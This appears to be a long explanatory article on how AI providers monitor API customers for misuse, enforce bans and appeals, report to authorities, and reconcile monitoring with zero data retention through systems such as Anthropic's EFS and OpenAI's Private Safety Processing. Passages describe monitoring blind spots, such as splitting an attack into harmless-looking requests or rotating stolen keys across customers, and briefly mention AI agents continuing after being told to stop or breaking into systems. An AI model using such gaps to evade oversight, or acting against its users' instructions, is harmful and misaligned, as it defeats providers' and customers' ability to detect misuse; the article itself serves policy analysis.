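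Some misuse appears to escape detection for a long time. Anthropic first identified the Central African operation after an outside tip, and the activist used stolen keys for a month, which was plenty of time to do damage. In several cyberattack cases, the attackers had already broken into organisations or stolen data before Anthropic stopped them, though detection may have prevented further attacks.

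The published cases aren't a representative sample. Anthropic calls the cases in its September report the most notable and novel it has found, so they are weak evidence of what misuse usually looks like. Providers also have an incentive to publicise their successes.

Outsiders can't easily check a provider's account of misuse. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* reports that independent security researchers disputed Anthropic's November 2025 claim that the attack was unprecedented. Anthropic had published no network addresses or domains that would have helped other investigators examine the attack. Its September 2026 report improved on this by including such details for many of the cases. Microsoft had also published its own analysis in July of a method used in the Russian operation, so Anthropic isn't the only source for that part of the case.

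A provider could get a better idea of what its monitoring misses by paying testers to run harmless imitations of misuse campaigns in its live traffic. It could then publish the share it caught and how long detection took. The results would cover only the kinds of campaign the testers thought to imitate, but they would be more informative than a count of banned accounts.

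## What happens when a provider finds misuse?

When a provider finds or suspects misuse, it can respond in several ways. The mildest is to delay an answer, and the most severe can take an application offline for all its users.

| Response | What the provider does | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed answer | Holds back the text while it runs extra checks | One end user |
| Refused request | Returns a refusal or an error | One end user |
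| Warning | Sends a notice of suspected violations | The customer |
| Blocked end user | Rejects all requests with that person's safety identifier | One end user |
| Suspended model | Withdraws access to a model, sometimes temporarily | One end user or the whole customer |
| Closed account | Ends access to its services | The customer and all its end users |
| Report to the authorities | Passes on details of the user and the content | The suspected person |

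A provider can skip enforcement steps. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company considers the severity of a violation, any earlier violations and its legal obligations. OpenAI tells users in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that a delay for an extra check doesn't by itself mean they have broken a rule.

### OpenAI's seven days

OpenAI describes two procedures for API customers. Both involve a period of seven days, but it works differently in each.

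The GPT-5 procedure currently targets suspicious biology and chemistry requests. If OpenAI cuts off access to the model, it usually does so seven days after the warning email. OpenAI doesn't say how many high-risk requests lead to a warning, and it says the criteria may change as usage changes or new models come out.

Under its cybersecurity procedure, OpenAI may suspend access to its most capable cybersecurity models while it reviews suspicious activity that has passed a threshold. The suspension appears to last seven days, during which requests fail with the error code `cyber_policy`. OpenAI tells customers who need access back sooner to contact support, so a customer may lose access before it can contest the suspension.

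If the customer sends safety identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. If it doesn't, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, and the documentation doesn't mention human review or warnings in that case.

Customers with zero data retention face the same suspensions, but OpenAI also acts on their individual requests, probably because it can't return to a stored conversation later. A suspicious request may return the code `cyber_policy` immediately or partway through a streamed answer. The code alone doesn't show whether one request has failed or the account has lost access, so the customer's software needs to check whether later requests succeed.

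OpenAI says it is still calibrating these systems and that they may flag legitimate security work, but it expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic.

### One user among 50,000

Suppose a tutoring company has 50,000 students and one of them keeps asking its GPT-5 tutor how to make a chemical weapon. Without safety identifiers, OpenAI can link the questions only to the company. OpenAI sends the company a warning, and the company has to find the student in its own records, if it has kept any. If the questions continue past the deadline, all 50,000 students may lose the tutor.

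If a company gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each student, OpenAI can block only the student involved when it is highly confident of a violation, and the others can carry on. OpenAI recommends creating the identifier by hashing the student's email address or user ID. Hashing always turns the same text into the same identifier, so the company can tell which student it belongs to. The company can also have OpenAI's notices about an identifier sent to its support staff.

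Identifiers take little work to add, but a company has to add them everywhere. If the tutor also offers voice lessons through OpenAI's Realtime API, the company must send the identifier separately for each voice session. Visitors who try the tutor without logging in have no user ID, so OpenAI suggests sending a session ID, which will usually identify a visit rather than a person. Companies that reach models through an intermediary may be able to send identifiers too. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes a service that passes them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

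Some software has no individual users, such as a program that sorts a company's invoices overnight. That is a good reason not to require user identifiers from every customer, but a weak reason to leave them optional for a chat product with thousands of users.

A blocked student can return with another email address unless the company prevents it. OpenAI suggests requiring users to log in, perhaps through an existing Google or Facebook account, and says that asking for a credit card or ID reduces the risk further. Many schoolchildren have neither, so a login issued by the school would probably work better for them.

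Identifiers don't fully protect the company, because the provider can still cut off the whole organisation after repeated violations. They can also make a mistake harder to correct. If the student was really writing an essay about gas attacks in the First World War, the student's identifier would stay blocked. The company could issue a new identifier, but that would look like the evasion the company is supposed to prevent.

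### Warnings and appeals

Anthropic also lets customers choose whether to send user IDs. Its *API Safeguards Tools* says hashed IDs help the company pinpoint violations, and advises customers to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules.

Anthropic's warnings to API customers depend on continuing violations across the whole account, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. A customer can dispute a warning by email. To appeal against a ban, a user logs in with the banned account and fills in a form. If Anthropic has put an organisation on hold, a member whose own account is in good standing can request a review. Anthropic says replies are currently slower than normal and gives no deadline.

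OpenAI includes an appeal link in its notices of warnings, suspensions and closures. It asks customers who appeal against a warning or closure to explain the activity on their account and, if someone else may have used the account, to give the dates and say what they have done to secure it. A company whose API key was stolen can use the appeal to explain requests it never sent. But OpenAI says only that it "may" give details and reasons for its decisions, so the company may not know which requests to explain.

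### What must a provider report?

US law requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. Providers must report the material as soon as reasonably possible after they have actual knowledge of it. In 2024, Congress extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of children.

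Congress also raised the fines. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can now be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing failure to report, compared with $150,000 before. Providers must also preserve the reported material for a year instead of 90 days, according to Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*.

US law doesn't require providers to search for child sexual abuse material, as PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A* explains, so the number of reports depends partly on how hard a provider looks. Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Most came from hash matching, which compares files with known abuse images, but 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones. Anthropic searches its own services and says its cloud partners have their own detection systems. According to Anthropic's *CSAM detection and reporting*, it notifies the user or organisation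 whenever it makes a report, so a customer should find out if one of its users has been reported.

OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the same six months, according to its *Trust & transparency*. It may have found fewer offenders than that, because it may send several reports about the same user or image. For scale, NCMEC received 21.3 million reports from all sources in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

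### When do providers call the police?

This reporting duty doesn't cover a user who seems to be planning a shooting, so providers set their own threshold for telling the police. OpenAI's threshold is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Its best-known decision not to report a user came in June 2025, after its systems flagged several days of conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, and some wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. OpenAI's leaders decided the case didn't meet the threshold, but the company banned the account.

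In February 2026 a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, and police identified the banned user as the suspect. The ban had stopped the user from getting more answers from that account, but OpenAI hadn't warned anyone about the user. OpenAI has since said it would report such an account today.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It had previously made about 15 to 30 a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. At that pace, the annual rate would be more than 25 times higher than before, but OpenAI hasn't said how many of the referrals led to arrests or proved mistaken. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027.

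Reporting too readily can also do harm. OpenAI has argued that police arriving unannounced can distress a young person and their family. Rijo describes a Brazilian case in which the authorities held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI passed on information about his conversations. They accused him of discussing plans to kill his son, which he denies. His lawyer says that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, which could make it harder to judge what he meant.

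Anthropic also makes voluntary reports. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two in six weeks and criticises the company for not publishing a threshold for making them.

The Canadian and Brazilian cases both involved ChatGPT, where OpenAI deals with the user directly. On the API, OpenAI may have only a hashed label for the user, and the police would need the API customer's help to identify that person.

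### How often are bans overturned?

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The earlier figures below come from Anthropic (2025) and later updates, except the appeals figures for late 2025, which are Anthropic's as quoted by the campaign site No AI Lockout.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
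|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the latest period, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. The company may have made more mistakes or become better at correcting them, but it's impossible to tell which from these figures.

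They also can't show how many bans were wrong. The 42,000 overturned bans equal about 0.4% of all bans in the period, but some innocent people never appeal. If 10.6% of all bans were wrong, about 1.2 million accounts would have been wrongly banned. That estimate is probably far too high, because people who run thousands of fake accounts have little reason to appeal each ban.

The bans may also cover more kinds of violation than they used to. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) mentioned only violations of the usage policy. By January 2026, Anthropic was also listing breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Many of the banned accounts may therefore not have made harmful requests.

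A company deciding whether to build on an API would learn little from these totals, because they don't separate API customers from chatbot users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no total for bans or appeals. OpenAI's EU report for 2025 covers enforcement for services such as ChatGPT and Sora, but not for the API. The report also counts warnings as suspensions, according to the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

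### Is the process fair?

In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts belonging to Belo, a Latin American fintech company. Anthropic's notice said that automated systems had detected many signs of violations and that staff had reviewed them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*. The notice didn't name the rule Belo had supposedly broken.

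Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X. More than 15 hours after his post went viral, he announced that Anthropic had restored the accounts. Molina said the case appeared to be a false positive, and Anthropic apologised. The publicity may have helped, but Anthropic said it had investigated Belo's appeal. The staff review mentioned in the notice had not prevented the mistake.

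API developers report similar problems. In *False Child exploitation policy violation warning from OpenAI?!*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer says they received a warning about the sexual exploitation of children, although their unreleased app only summarised photographs of wine menus and nobody had used its API key for 24 days. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer who used OpenAI's coding agent says that the reply to their appeal identified neither the prompt nor the rule at issue. Both accounts show how hard it is to answer an accusation without seeing the evidence, but they give only the aggrieved developers' side and don't show how common such mistakes are.

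Another complaint is that developers are penalized for what their users do. A post in *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information* argues that the model should refuse a bad request rather than answer it and have it count against the developer. This is partly right, because if the model answers normally, the developer may not know anything is wrong until the warning arrives. But refusals can fail, and only the developer can stop a blocked user from signing up again.

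A week may also be too short to fix the problem. In an older thread, *API Policy Violation Warning*, a developer with thousands of users said they might need more than 14 days to find the cause and release an update.

Providers have good reasons to act quickly and keep some details secret. A user getting help with a weapon could do a lot of damage while waiting for a hearing, and a full explanation would show attackers how to avoid detection. The number of bans also makes individual review difficult. If staff spent five minutes on each of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans, the work would occupy about 950 people full-time for six months.

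These reasons are much weaker once a customer has appealed. It would take about 200 people to spend half an hour on each of the 398,000 appeals, and a large provider could afford to employ them. Anthropic already names a category when its classifiers block a request, so naming the rule and the dates behind a ban would usually reveal little. Unless the danger is immediate, a provider could also suspend an established business's suspicious users or the API key involved before closing the whole account.

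A customer can depend less on one provider by keeping an account with a second, but that doesn't make switching easy. Belo already had access to Google's Gemini when it lost Claude. Molina said moving to Gemini would have meant losing conversation histories and the processes his staff had built around Claude, according to Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*.

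## Can a provider detect misuse without keeping its customers' data?

A provider needs some record of last week's requests to compare them with today's. Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let it keep one, because the record may contain account details, patients' notes or confidential legal advice.

The law doesn't always prevent a provider from keeping its customers' data. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets a company use an outside processor under a suitable contract, so CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the restriction when it reports that storing proprietary data with Anthropic would violate the GDPR. Anthropic's arrangement for US health data also relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs rather than immediate deletion.

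Much of the difficulty is practical. Customers told Anthropic that when they add a company that holds their data, they have to notify all their own customers, update contracts and meet internal storage and auditing rules. Many must also restrict who sees certain records, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. These customers' staff have the training and clearance to read such records, but a provider's staff don't.

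Some customers also worry that a provider will hand their data to a government, which it cannot do if it has not kept the data. The security research firm Securosis asked whether Anthropic could be trusted not to hand data to the US government under pressure.

### Plain zero data retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider keeps no prompts or answers, but classifiers still check each exchange as it passes. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results to enforce its usage policy, so it can still see when an account repeatedly triggers a classifier. But if an attack is spread over ten requests that each look harmless, Anthropic has no stored text to review them together.

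ZDR also doesn't cover every API feature. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company keeps batch jobs for 29 days and uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. The API usually doesn't block ZDR customers from using these features. A law firm with a ZDR agreement that uploads a contract as a file therefore leaves a copy with Anthropic, even though the agreement still covers its ordinary requests.

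### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including for customers that had zero data retention (ZDR). The rule also covers later models of similar ability, which Anthropic calls Covered Models. Customers could turn on retention in one workspace and keep ZDR in the others.

Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the data by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

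The rule caused particular trouble on Amazon Bedrock, where customers had to allow data sharing with Anthropic. Securosis complained that Amazon had introduced the setting without warning and that a single command could change it for a whole account. InfoQ (2026) reported that the models were available there for only three days before Anthropic had them withdrawn to comply with a US export control directive. Teams that had switched on data sharing then had to restore their earlier settings themselves.

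In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic said its data retention rule would be unpopular and posed real risks to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. It still considered retention essential.

The argument for keeping records is strong, but it doesn't establish how long to keep them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic asks for "a meaningful period of time" without arguing that the period must be 30 days. In the earlier invented example, forty suspicious requests multiplied the odds of misuse by about 36,000. If the attacker spread them evenly over 120 days, only about ten would fall within any 30-day period, and they would multiply the odds by only 14. A 30-day record would cover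 all of a three-week attack with a stolen key, but only part of a distillation campaign that lasted months.

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it said would let it look for patterns while still offering zero data retention (ZDR). On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Competition probably didn't prompt Anthropic to start this work, though it may have added pressure. More than 100 customers had helped design EFS, and security experts from eight members of a financial-sector group had spent months on it.

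Anthropic also gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. The public beta opened on 23 November, so for almost twelve weeks some customers could use these models without the records that Anthropic had called essential. The exemption on Bedrock lasts until 31 December, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Anthropic accepted weaker monitoring for a while, perhaps because it judged that established companies posed little risk or that it needed their business.

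### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's design comes in two forms. In one, for ZDR customers, prompts and answers stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. In the other, which OpenAI was still developing in August, they are stored on OpenAI's servers but encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff have no copy of the keys.

OpenAI's existing safeguards still check each exchange. The new software then examines related exchanges together. It might detect someone repeatedly probing a safeguard, or an AI agent that continues after its user has told it to stop.

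When the software finds a problem, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records. If it wants to appeal, it can show OpenAI the relevant text.

This protects privacy much better than letting OpenAI's staff read flagged conversations, but it could make enforcement less accurate. A hospital's security team testing its own network might be flagged with the same category and severity as a criminal attacking it. OpenAI couldn't tell them apart without more information, and the hospital might have to reveal confidential text to show that its testing was legitimate. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI had given few details about how the system would handle false positives.

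OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. In its August announcement, the company didn't specify how long the records last or how often its software reads them. It also didn't explain how the software can read encrypted text without giving anyone at OpenAI a way to read it too.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic has described its system in more detail. Suppose a thief steals an API key from a bank that uses EFS, then spends a week asking Claude for help with a cyberattack, splitting the work into small requests that each look harmless.

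1. Anthropic's classifiers check each request and answer as usual, and let them through.
2. The system writes an encrypted record of each exchange to the bank's own cloud storage. The record may include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning. Anthropic and its cloud partners then delete their temporary copies.
3. The bank holds the encryption keys, controls access to the storage and keeps the records for 30 days.
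4. Monitoring software made by Anthropic scans the stored records for patterns across requests. It looks for signs of serious misuse, such as a stolen key or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.
5. If it finds a pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. The bank can collect the alert from its storage or through an API, and feed it into its existing security software.
6. The bank's security team investigates, decides how to respond and reports back to Anthropic.

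Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that the scans would be occasional and take 15 minutes, and that the cloud service would run the software (*Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). Anthropic has also said that the software examines a "rolling window" of traffic. Help Net Security noted in September that the company hadn't said how long the window was, which makes it hard to judge how much an attacker could hide by working slowly.

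According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, a Safety Case contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or answers. Anthropic also gets an alert and some data about the monitoring, but not the text.

The bank's staff can't directly read the encrypted records either, even though they are in the bank's own storage, according to Anthropic's documentation as reported in Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). One likely reason is that the records can include the model's hidden reasoning, which a competitor could use for distillation. A customer therefore needs its own readable logs to look up a flagged exchange without Anthropic's tools.

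Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage, data transfers and the use of encryption keys. Turow expects the extra storage cost to be immaterial. Some customers may care more about losing features. On Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers only ordinary requests through the Messages API. EFS customers can't run Anthropic's hosted agents or submit new jobs to the batch service, which processes large numbers of requests in the background.

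The table compares the two new systems with plain ZDR and with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Plain ZDR | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | With Anthropic or a cloud company | Nowhere after processing, with some exceptions | With the customer, or with OpenAI in encrypted form | In the customer's cloud storage |
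| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless the customer opts to manage them | Nobody, as there is no stored text | The customer | The customer |
| What the software examines | Single exchanges and patterns | Single exchanges | Single exchanges and patterns | Single exchanges and patterns |
| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | The provider | The customer; OpenAI gets the category and severity | The customer; Anthropic gets an alert without the text |
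| Who can read flagged text | Approved reviewers at Anthropic | The provider, if it keeps the text under an exception | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer, from its own logs |
| Who decides what to do | Anthropic | The provider | The customer investigates; OpenAI can restrict access | The customer investigates and reports back |

Where the records are stored doesn't determine who can read them. According to Google Cloud's documentation, abuse logs stay in the customer's environment for up to 30 days but aren't encrypted with customer-managed keys. Google's staff may review flagged prompts from customers on its standard online terms, while customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from human review.

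### Confidential computing and private inference

Encryption protects a stored record, but monitoring software has to decrypt the record to read it. An administrator who controls the computer could then normally copy the text from its memory. If a provider promises that its staff can't do this, the customer usually has to trust the provider's internal controls.

Confidential computing moves some of that trust to the hardware. The processor runs a program in a protected area and encrypts the memory the program uses, so even the computer's administrator can't read it. The customer still needs to know which program is running there, because a malicious one could send the text elsewhere.

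Remote attestation provides that check. The processor calculates the program's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it with the chip's secret key. The customer's system checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program the customer has approved. It releases the decryption key only if the hashes match.

A provider could use confidential computing to let monitoring software read a bank's records and send out only a category and a severity score. Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor Anthropic's September one mentions this method, so a customer shouldn't assume that either system uses it.

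OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while the model processes them. ZDR and customer-held storage protect the text only after the model has answered. Metz reported in November that private inference was in alpha, an early stage of testing. The provider's classifiers would have to run in the same protected area as the model, or they would have no text to check.

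Sai Deep Tetali leads the OpenAI team that works on this kind of infrastructure. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, he argues that these techniques can give guarantees that are stronger than a written policy's and that others can audit. He also lists difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

When a provider changes its monitoring software to catch a new kind of attack, the software's hash changes and customers have to approve the new version. If they take a month to review it, the old software will miss the attack during that month. If they approve every update automatically, attestation shows only that the provider's latest program is running, not that it is safe. Publishing the code would let customers inspect it but would also help attackers. An independent auditor could examine the program in private and publish the approved hash, though customers would then have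 to trust the auditor and the chip's manufacturer.

### What can customers check for themselves?

A customer can confirm that records arrive in its storage, check the logs of when its keys were used, and disable a key. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* says that within about an hour of a customer disabling its key, Anthropic can no longer decrypt the data that the key protects.

It is much harder to confirm that a provider has deleted its temporary copies or that the monitoring software sends back only what the provider describes. In comments carried by the Chinese trade site CBINEWS (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said he considers the design of OpenAI's system entirely feasible and sees verification as the difficult part. He adds that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information, so a customer should ask what the provider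 keeps as well as what it deletes.

Customers could test how well the monitoring works. With the provider's permission, a bank could run a harmless imitation of an attack through its account and see whether it receives an alert. Under ordinary retention, alerts go to the provider instead, so the customer might never learn whether the monitor detected the test. One test would show little about real attackers, but results from dozens of customers would be useful evidence.

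The privacy protections may also make detection worse. Anthropic doesn't use EFS data to train its classifiers, so it can't learn directly from the conversations they misjudge. It has to rely on customers to report whether each alert was right. Its investigators also can't reread old conversations after an outside tip. They could add the information from the tip to the scanning software, but only the customer could investigate any match.

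Misuse spread across several customers is harder to detect. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's September report rotated through stolen keys. If the keys had come from four companies with EFS, each company would have held a quarter of the evidence in separate storage under its own encryption key. Software that scans each company's records separately might not find enough in any one set to raise an alert. Anthropic and OpenAI say they want to detect activity across accounts, but neither explains in its announcements whether its software can combine different customers' records.

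### If the customer ignores an alert or is the abuser

These systems work best when the customer is a victim. A bank whose key has been stolen wants to stop the thief, and its own security team can tell more easily than Anthropic whether an employee sent the requests. The same is true if one of the bank's AI agents starts breaking into systems without permission.

The bank still needs people to read the alerts. If it sends a million requests a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000, its staff will have ten false alerts to investigate each day. Anthropic did this work under the 30-day rule. A small company without a security team might leave the alerts unread, and a real attack could continue.

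A more serious problem arises if the customer itself is the abuser. If the dating-app studio described earlier had used EFS, the Safety Case would have gone to the studio. The studio could have replied that its app offered harmless role-play, and nobody at Anthropic could have read the conversations to check. The alert would also have shown the studio that it needed to hide its activity better.

In such a case, the provider can still refuse requests with its ordinary classifiers, and it knows what kind of possible misuse the monitor flagged. OpenAI says it may act on this limited information. Anthropic's usage policy still applies to EFS customers, but its September announcement only describes the flags going to the customer, whose "people take it from there". The announcement gives no deadline for a reply and no penalty for ignoring an alert.

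A reasonable rule would be to restrict the account if the customer leaves a severe alert unanswered for a set time or dismisses several without a convincing explanation. The provider would also have to stop serving the model if the customer disabled its key or deleted its records, since an abuser could otherwise switch off the monitoring.

At present, the main protection is that providers choose who gets these arrangements. A large bank with regulators, auditors and a reputation to lose is unlikely to be a front for criminals, so it makes sense to start with such companies. But this means that getting the privacy of EFS depends partly on whether the provider already trusts the customer. A new company with equally sensitive data may have to accept ordinary retention or use a less capable model.

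### Exceptions for child-abuse images and flagged conversations

No version of ZDR removes a provider's legal duty to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Even for ZDR customers, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible abuse so that its staff can review and report them. Private Safety Processing doesn't change this.

The exception is necessary because an abuser could otherwise avoid a report by using a ZDR account. But it also applies to images flagged by mistake. If a children's hospital sends a photograph of a patient's rash and a classifier flags it by mistake, someone at OpenAI may see the photograph. Even with ZDR, then, the hospital cannot guarantee families that no outsider will ever view their images.

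Anthropic's written exception is much broader. Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep data when the law requires it or when its automated systems have flagged the data, and it may keep the prompts and answers from a flagged session for up to two years. The exception isn't limited to child abuse, so it could cover a security team's legitimate work if a classifier wrongly flagged that work as an attack.

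How this applies to EFS is less clear. Anthropic's documentation treats EFS as a form of ZDR, and its exception for flagged data covers ZDR arrangements in general. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can review conversations under EFS. A bank or law firm should therefore get Anthropic to state in the contract whether it can ever keep a flagged conversation and who could read it.

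## What must the company that builds on the API do itself?

A customer that keeps its own records also has to investigate its own alerts. It has other duties because the provider sees requests and answers but little of the rest of the product. The provider usually can't tell how old the users are, whether a doctor checks the advice, or what the customer promises in its advertising. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* says customers are "best positioned" to deal with the risks of their own products because they control the design and the user base.

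The table shows how three providers divide the work.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works automatically | Trained refusals, safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks, abuse monitoring | Trained refusals, classifiers, misuse monitoring, reports of child sexual abuse material | Trained refusals, fixed blocks on the worst harms, logs for detecting misuse |
| Available as a tool | Free moderation service, the open-weight classifier gpt-oss-safeguard, ready-made teen-safety policies | Extra safety filters, free on request; a child-safety prompt that Anthropic may supply | Adjustable filters in five categories, off by default on recent models |
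| Left to the customer | Log-ins and age checks, human review, a way for users to report problems | Age checks, telling users that they are talking to an AI, human review | Choosing filter settings, keeping under-18s out, testing |

Google's fixed protections vary by product. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms that developers can't unblock. *Safety and content filters*, which covers Google's cloud platform, describes fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information.

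### Duties in the usage policies

Anthropic's revised usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, and OpenAI's followed on 20 November. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes its changes on children and high-stakes uses as clarifications.

Many forbidden uses, such as running scams, are things no honest company would do, but some bans affect legal businesses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid real-money gambling, political campaigning, and inferring people's emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids sexually explicit content, so a publisher of erotic fiction would have to use another provider.

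Human review is probably the most expensive duty. OpenAI requires it before software takes high-stakes actions in fields such as credit, housing, employment, insurance and medicine. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a high-risk recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it, or before anyone acts on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, and a licence if the law requires one for that work.

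An application that suggests what is causing a user's symptoms would face different rules from each provider. Anthropic would require a clinician to check each suggestion from Claude before the user saw it. OpenAI requires "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional, which is less clear about when the professional must step in. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid using the API to provide medical advice.

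Anthropic exempts general information, so the same application could explain how asthma works without a clinician's review. It also exempts some decisions that are wholly in a person's favour. An insurer may let Claude approve and pay a claim in full, but a person must review a rejection or a reduced payment. This is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, because a wrong rejection harms the claimant, whereas the insurer bears the cost of a claim paid by mistake.

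Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* applied the review requirement only to outputs that consumers see. The current policy has no such limit, so a company that uses Claude internally to rank job applicants also needs a qualified reviewer. Anthropic has also added rules for equipment that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it, and limits on speed, force or temperature must work independently of the model.

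A provider can rarely tell from its own records whether a customer follows these rules, because the review happens on the customer's side, after the API has returned its answer. The provider would see the same traffic whether the reviewer read each recommendation carefully or approved it in two seconds.

Disclosure takes less work and is easier to check. Anthropic requires companies to tell users of every consumer-facing chatbot that they are talking to an AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface. Companies must also tell people who receive high-risk advice or decisions that AI helped produce them, but they needn't name Claude in either case. OpenAI's usage policies ban deceit and impersonation but have no general requirement to disclose AI use, though local law may impose one.

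### Rules for products that children use

Google's terms for the Gemini API rule out applications that are aimed at under-18s or that under-18s are likely to use. A homework helper sold to parents would probably break this rule, because their children would use it.

OpenAI and Anthropic allow companies to build products for minors on certain conditions. Anthropic restricts its own consumer apps to adults, but it opened its API to these products because young people could benefit from uses such as tutoring and test preparation, according to its *Updating our usage policy*.

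Both companies expect customers to filter content, monitor conversations and, where appropriate, check ages. Anthropic also wants customers to state publicly that they comply with child safety and privacy laws, such as COPPA, the US law on children's online privacy.

OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* also requires a customer to set up zero data retention before using OpenAI's services to process personal data from children under 13, or under the local age of digital consent. This protects children's privacy, but it leaves the customer to watch for problems that develop over several days and to protect the records it keeps to do so.

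Both providers can audit these customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes its safeguards for minors compulsory, but enforcement may be lenient. Anthropic says it "may ask" a customer with many violations to put the safeguards in place if it hasn't already. It may then suspend the customer if they don't comply or the violations continue.

### Tools for screening and narrowing

A moderation endpoint is a separate service that scores text for harmful content. OpenAI offers one free, and a customer can also request the scores together with the model's answer. The customer must decide whether its application then shows the answer, withholds it or alerts a person.

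Google's adjustable filters block text automatically. Google's *Safety settings* lists five categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. In each category, the customer can block only text that is very likely to be unsafe, or lower the threshold to block more. On Gemini 2.5 and later models, all five filters are off unless the customer turns them on. Google says the models' default behaviour is good enough for most uses.

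The filters rate how likely text is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although the second sentence describes something worse. A children's application could therefore block the first sentence and allow the second.

Standard categories also fit some products badly. With the gpt-oss-safeguard classifier, a customer can apply its own written policy instead. For example, a school could allow a textbook account of human reproduction but block sexual role-play. The customer can run the classifier on its own servers, so it needn't send children's messages to another company for screening. But it then has to provide the computing power, and its users may wait longer for answers.

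Writing a good policy is difficult too. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard on six risks to teenagers:

- graphic violence
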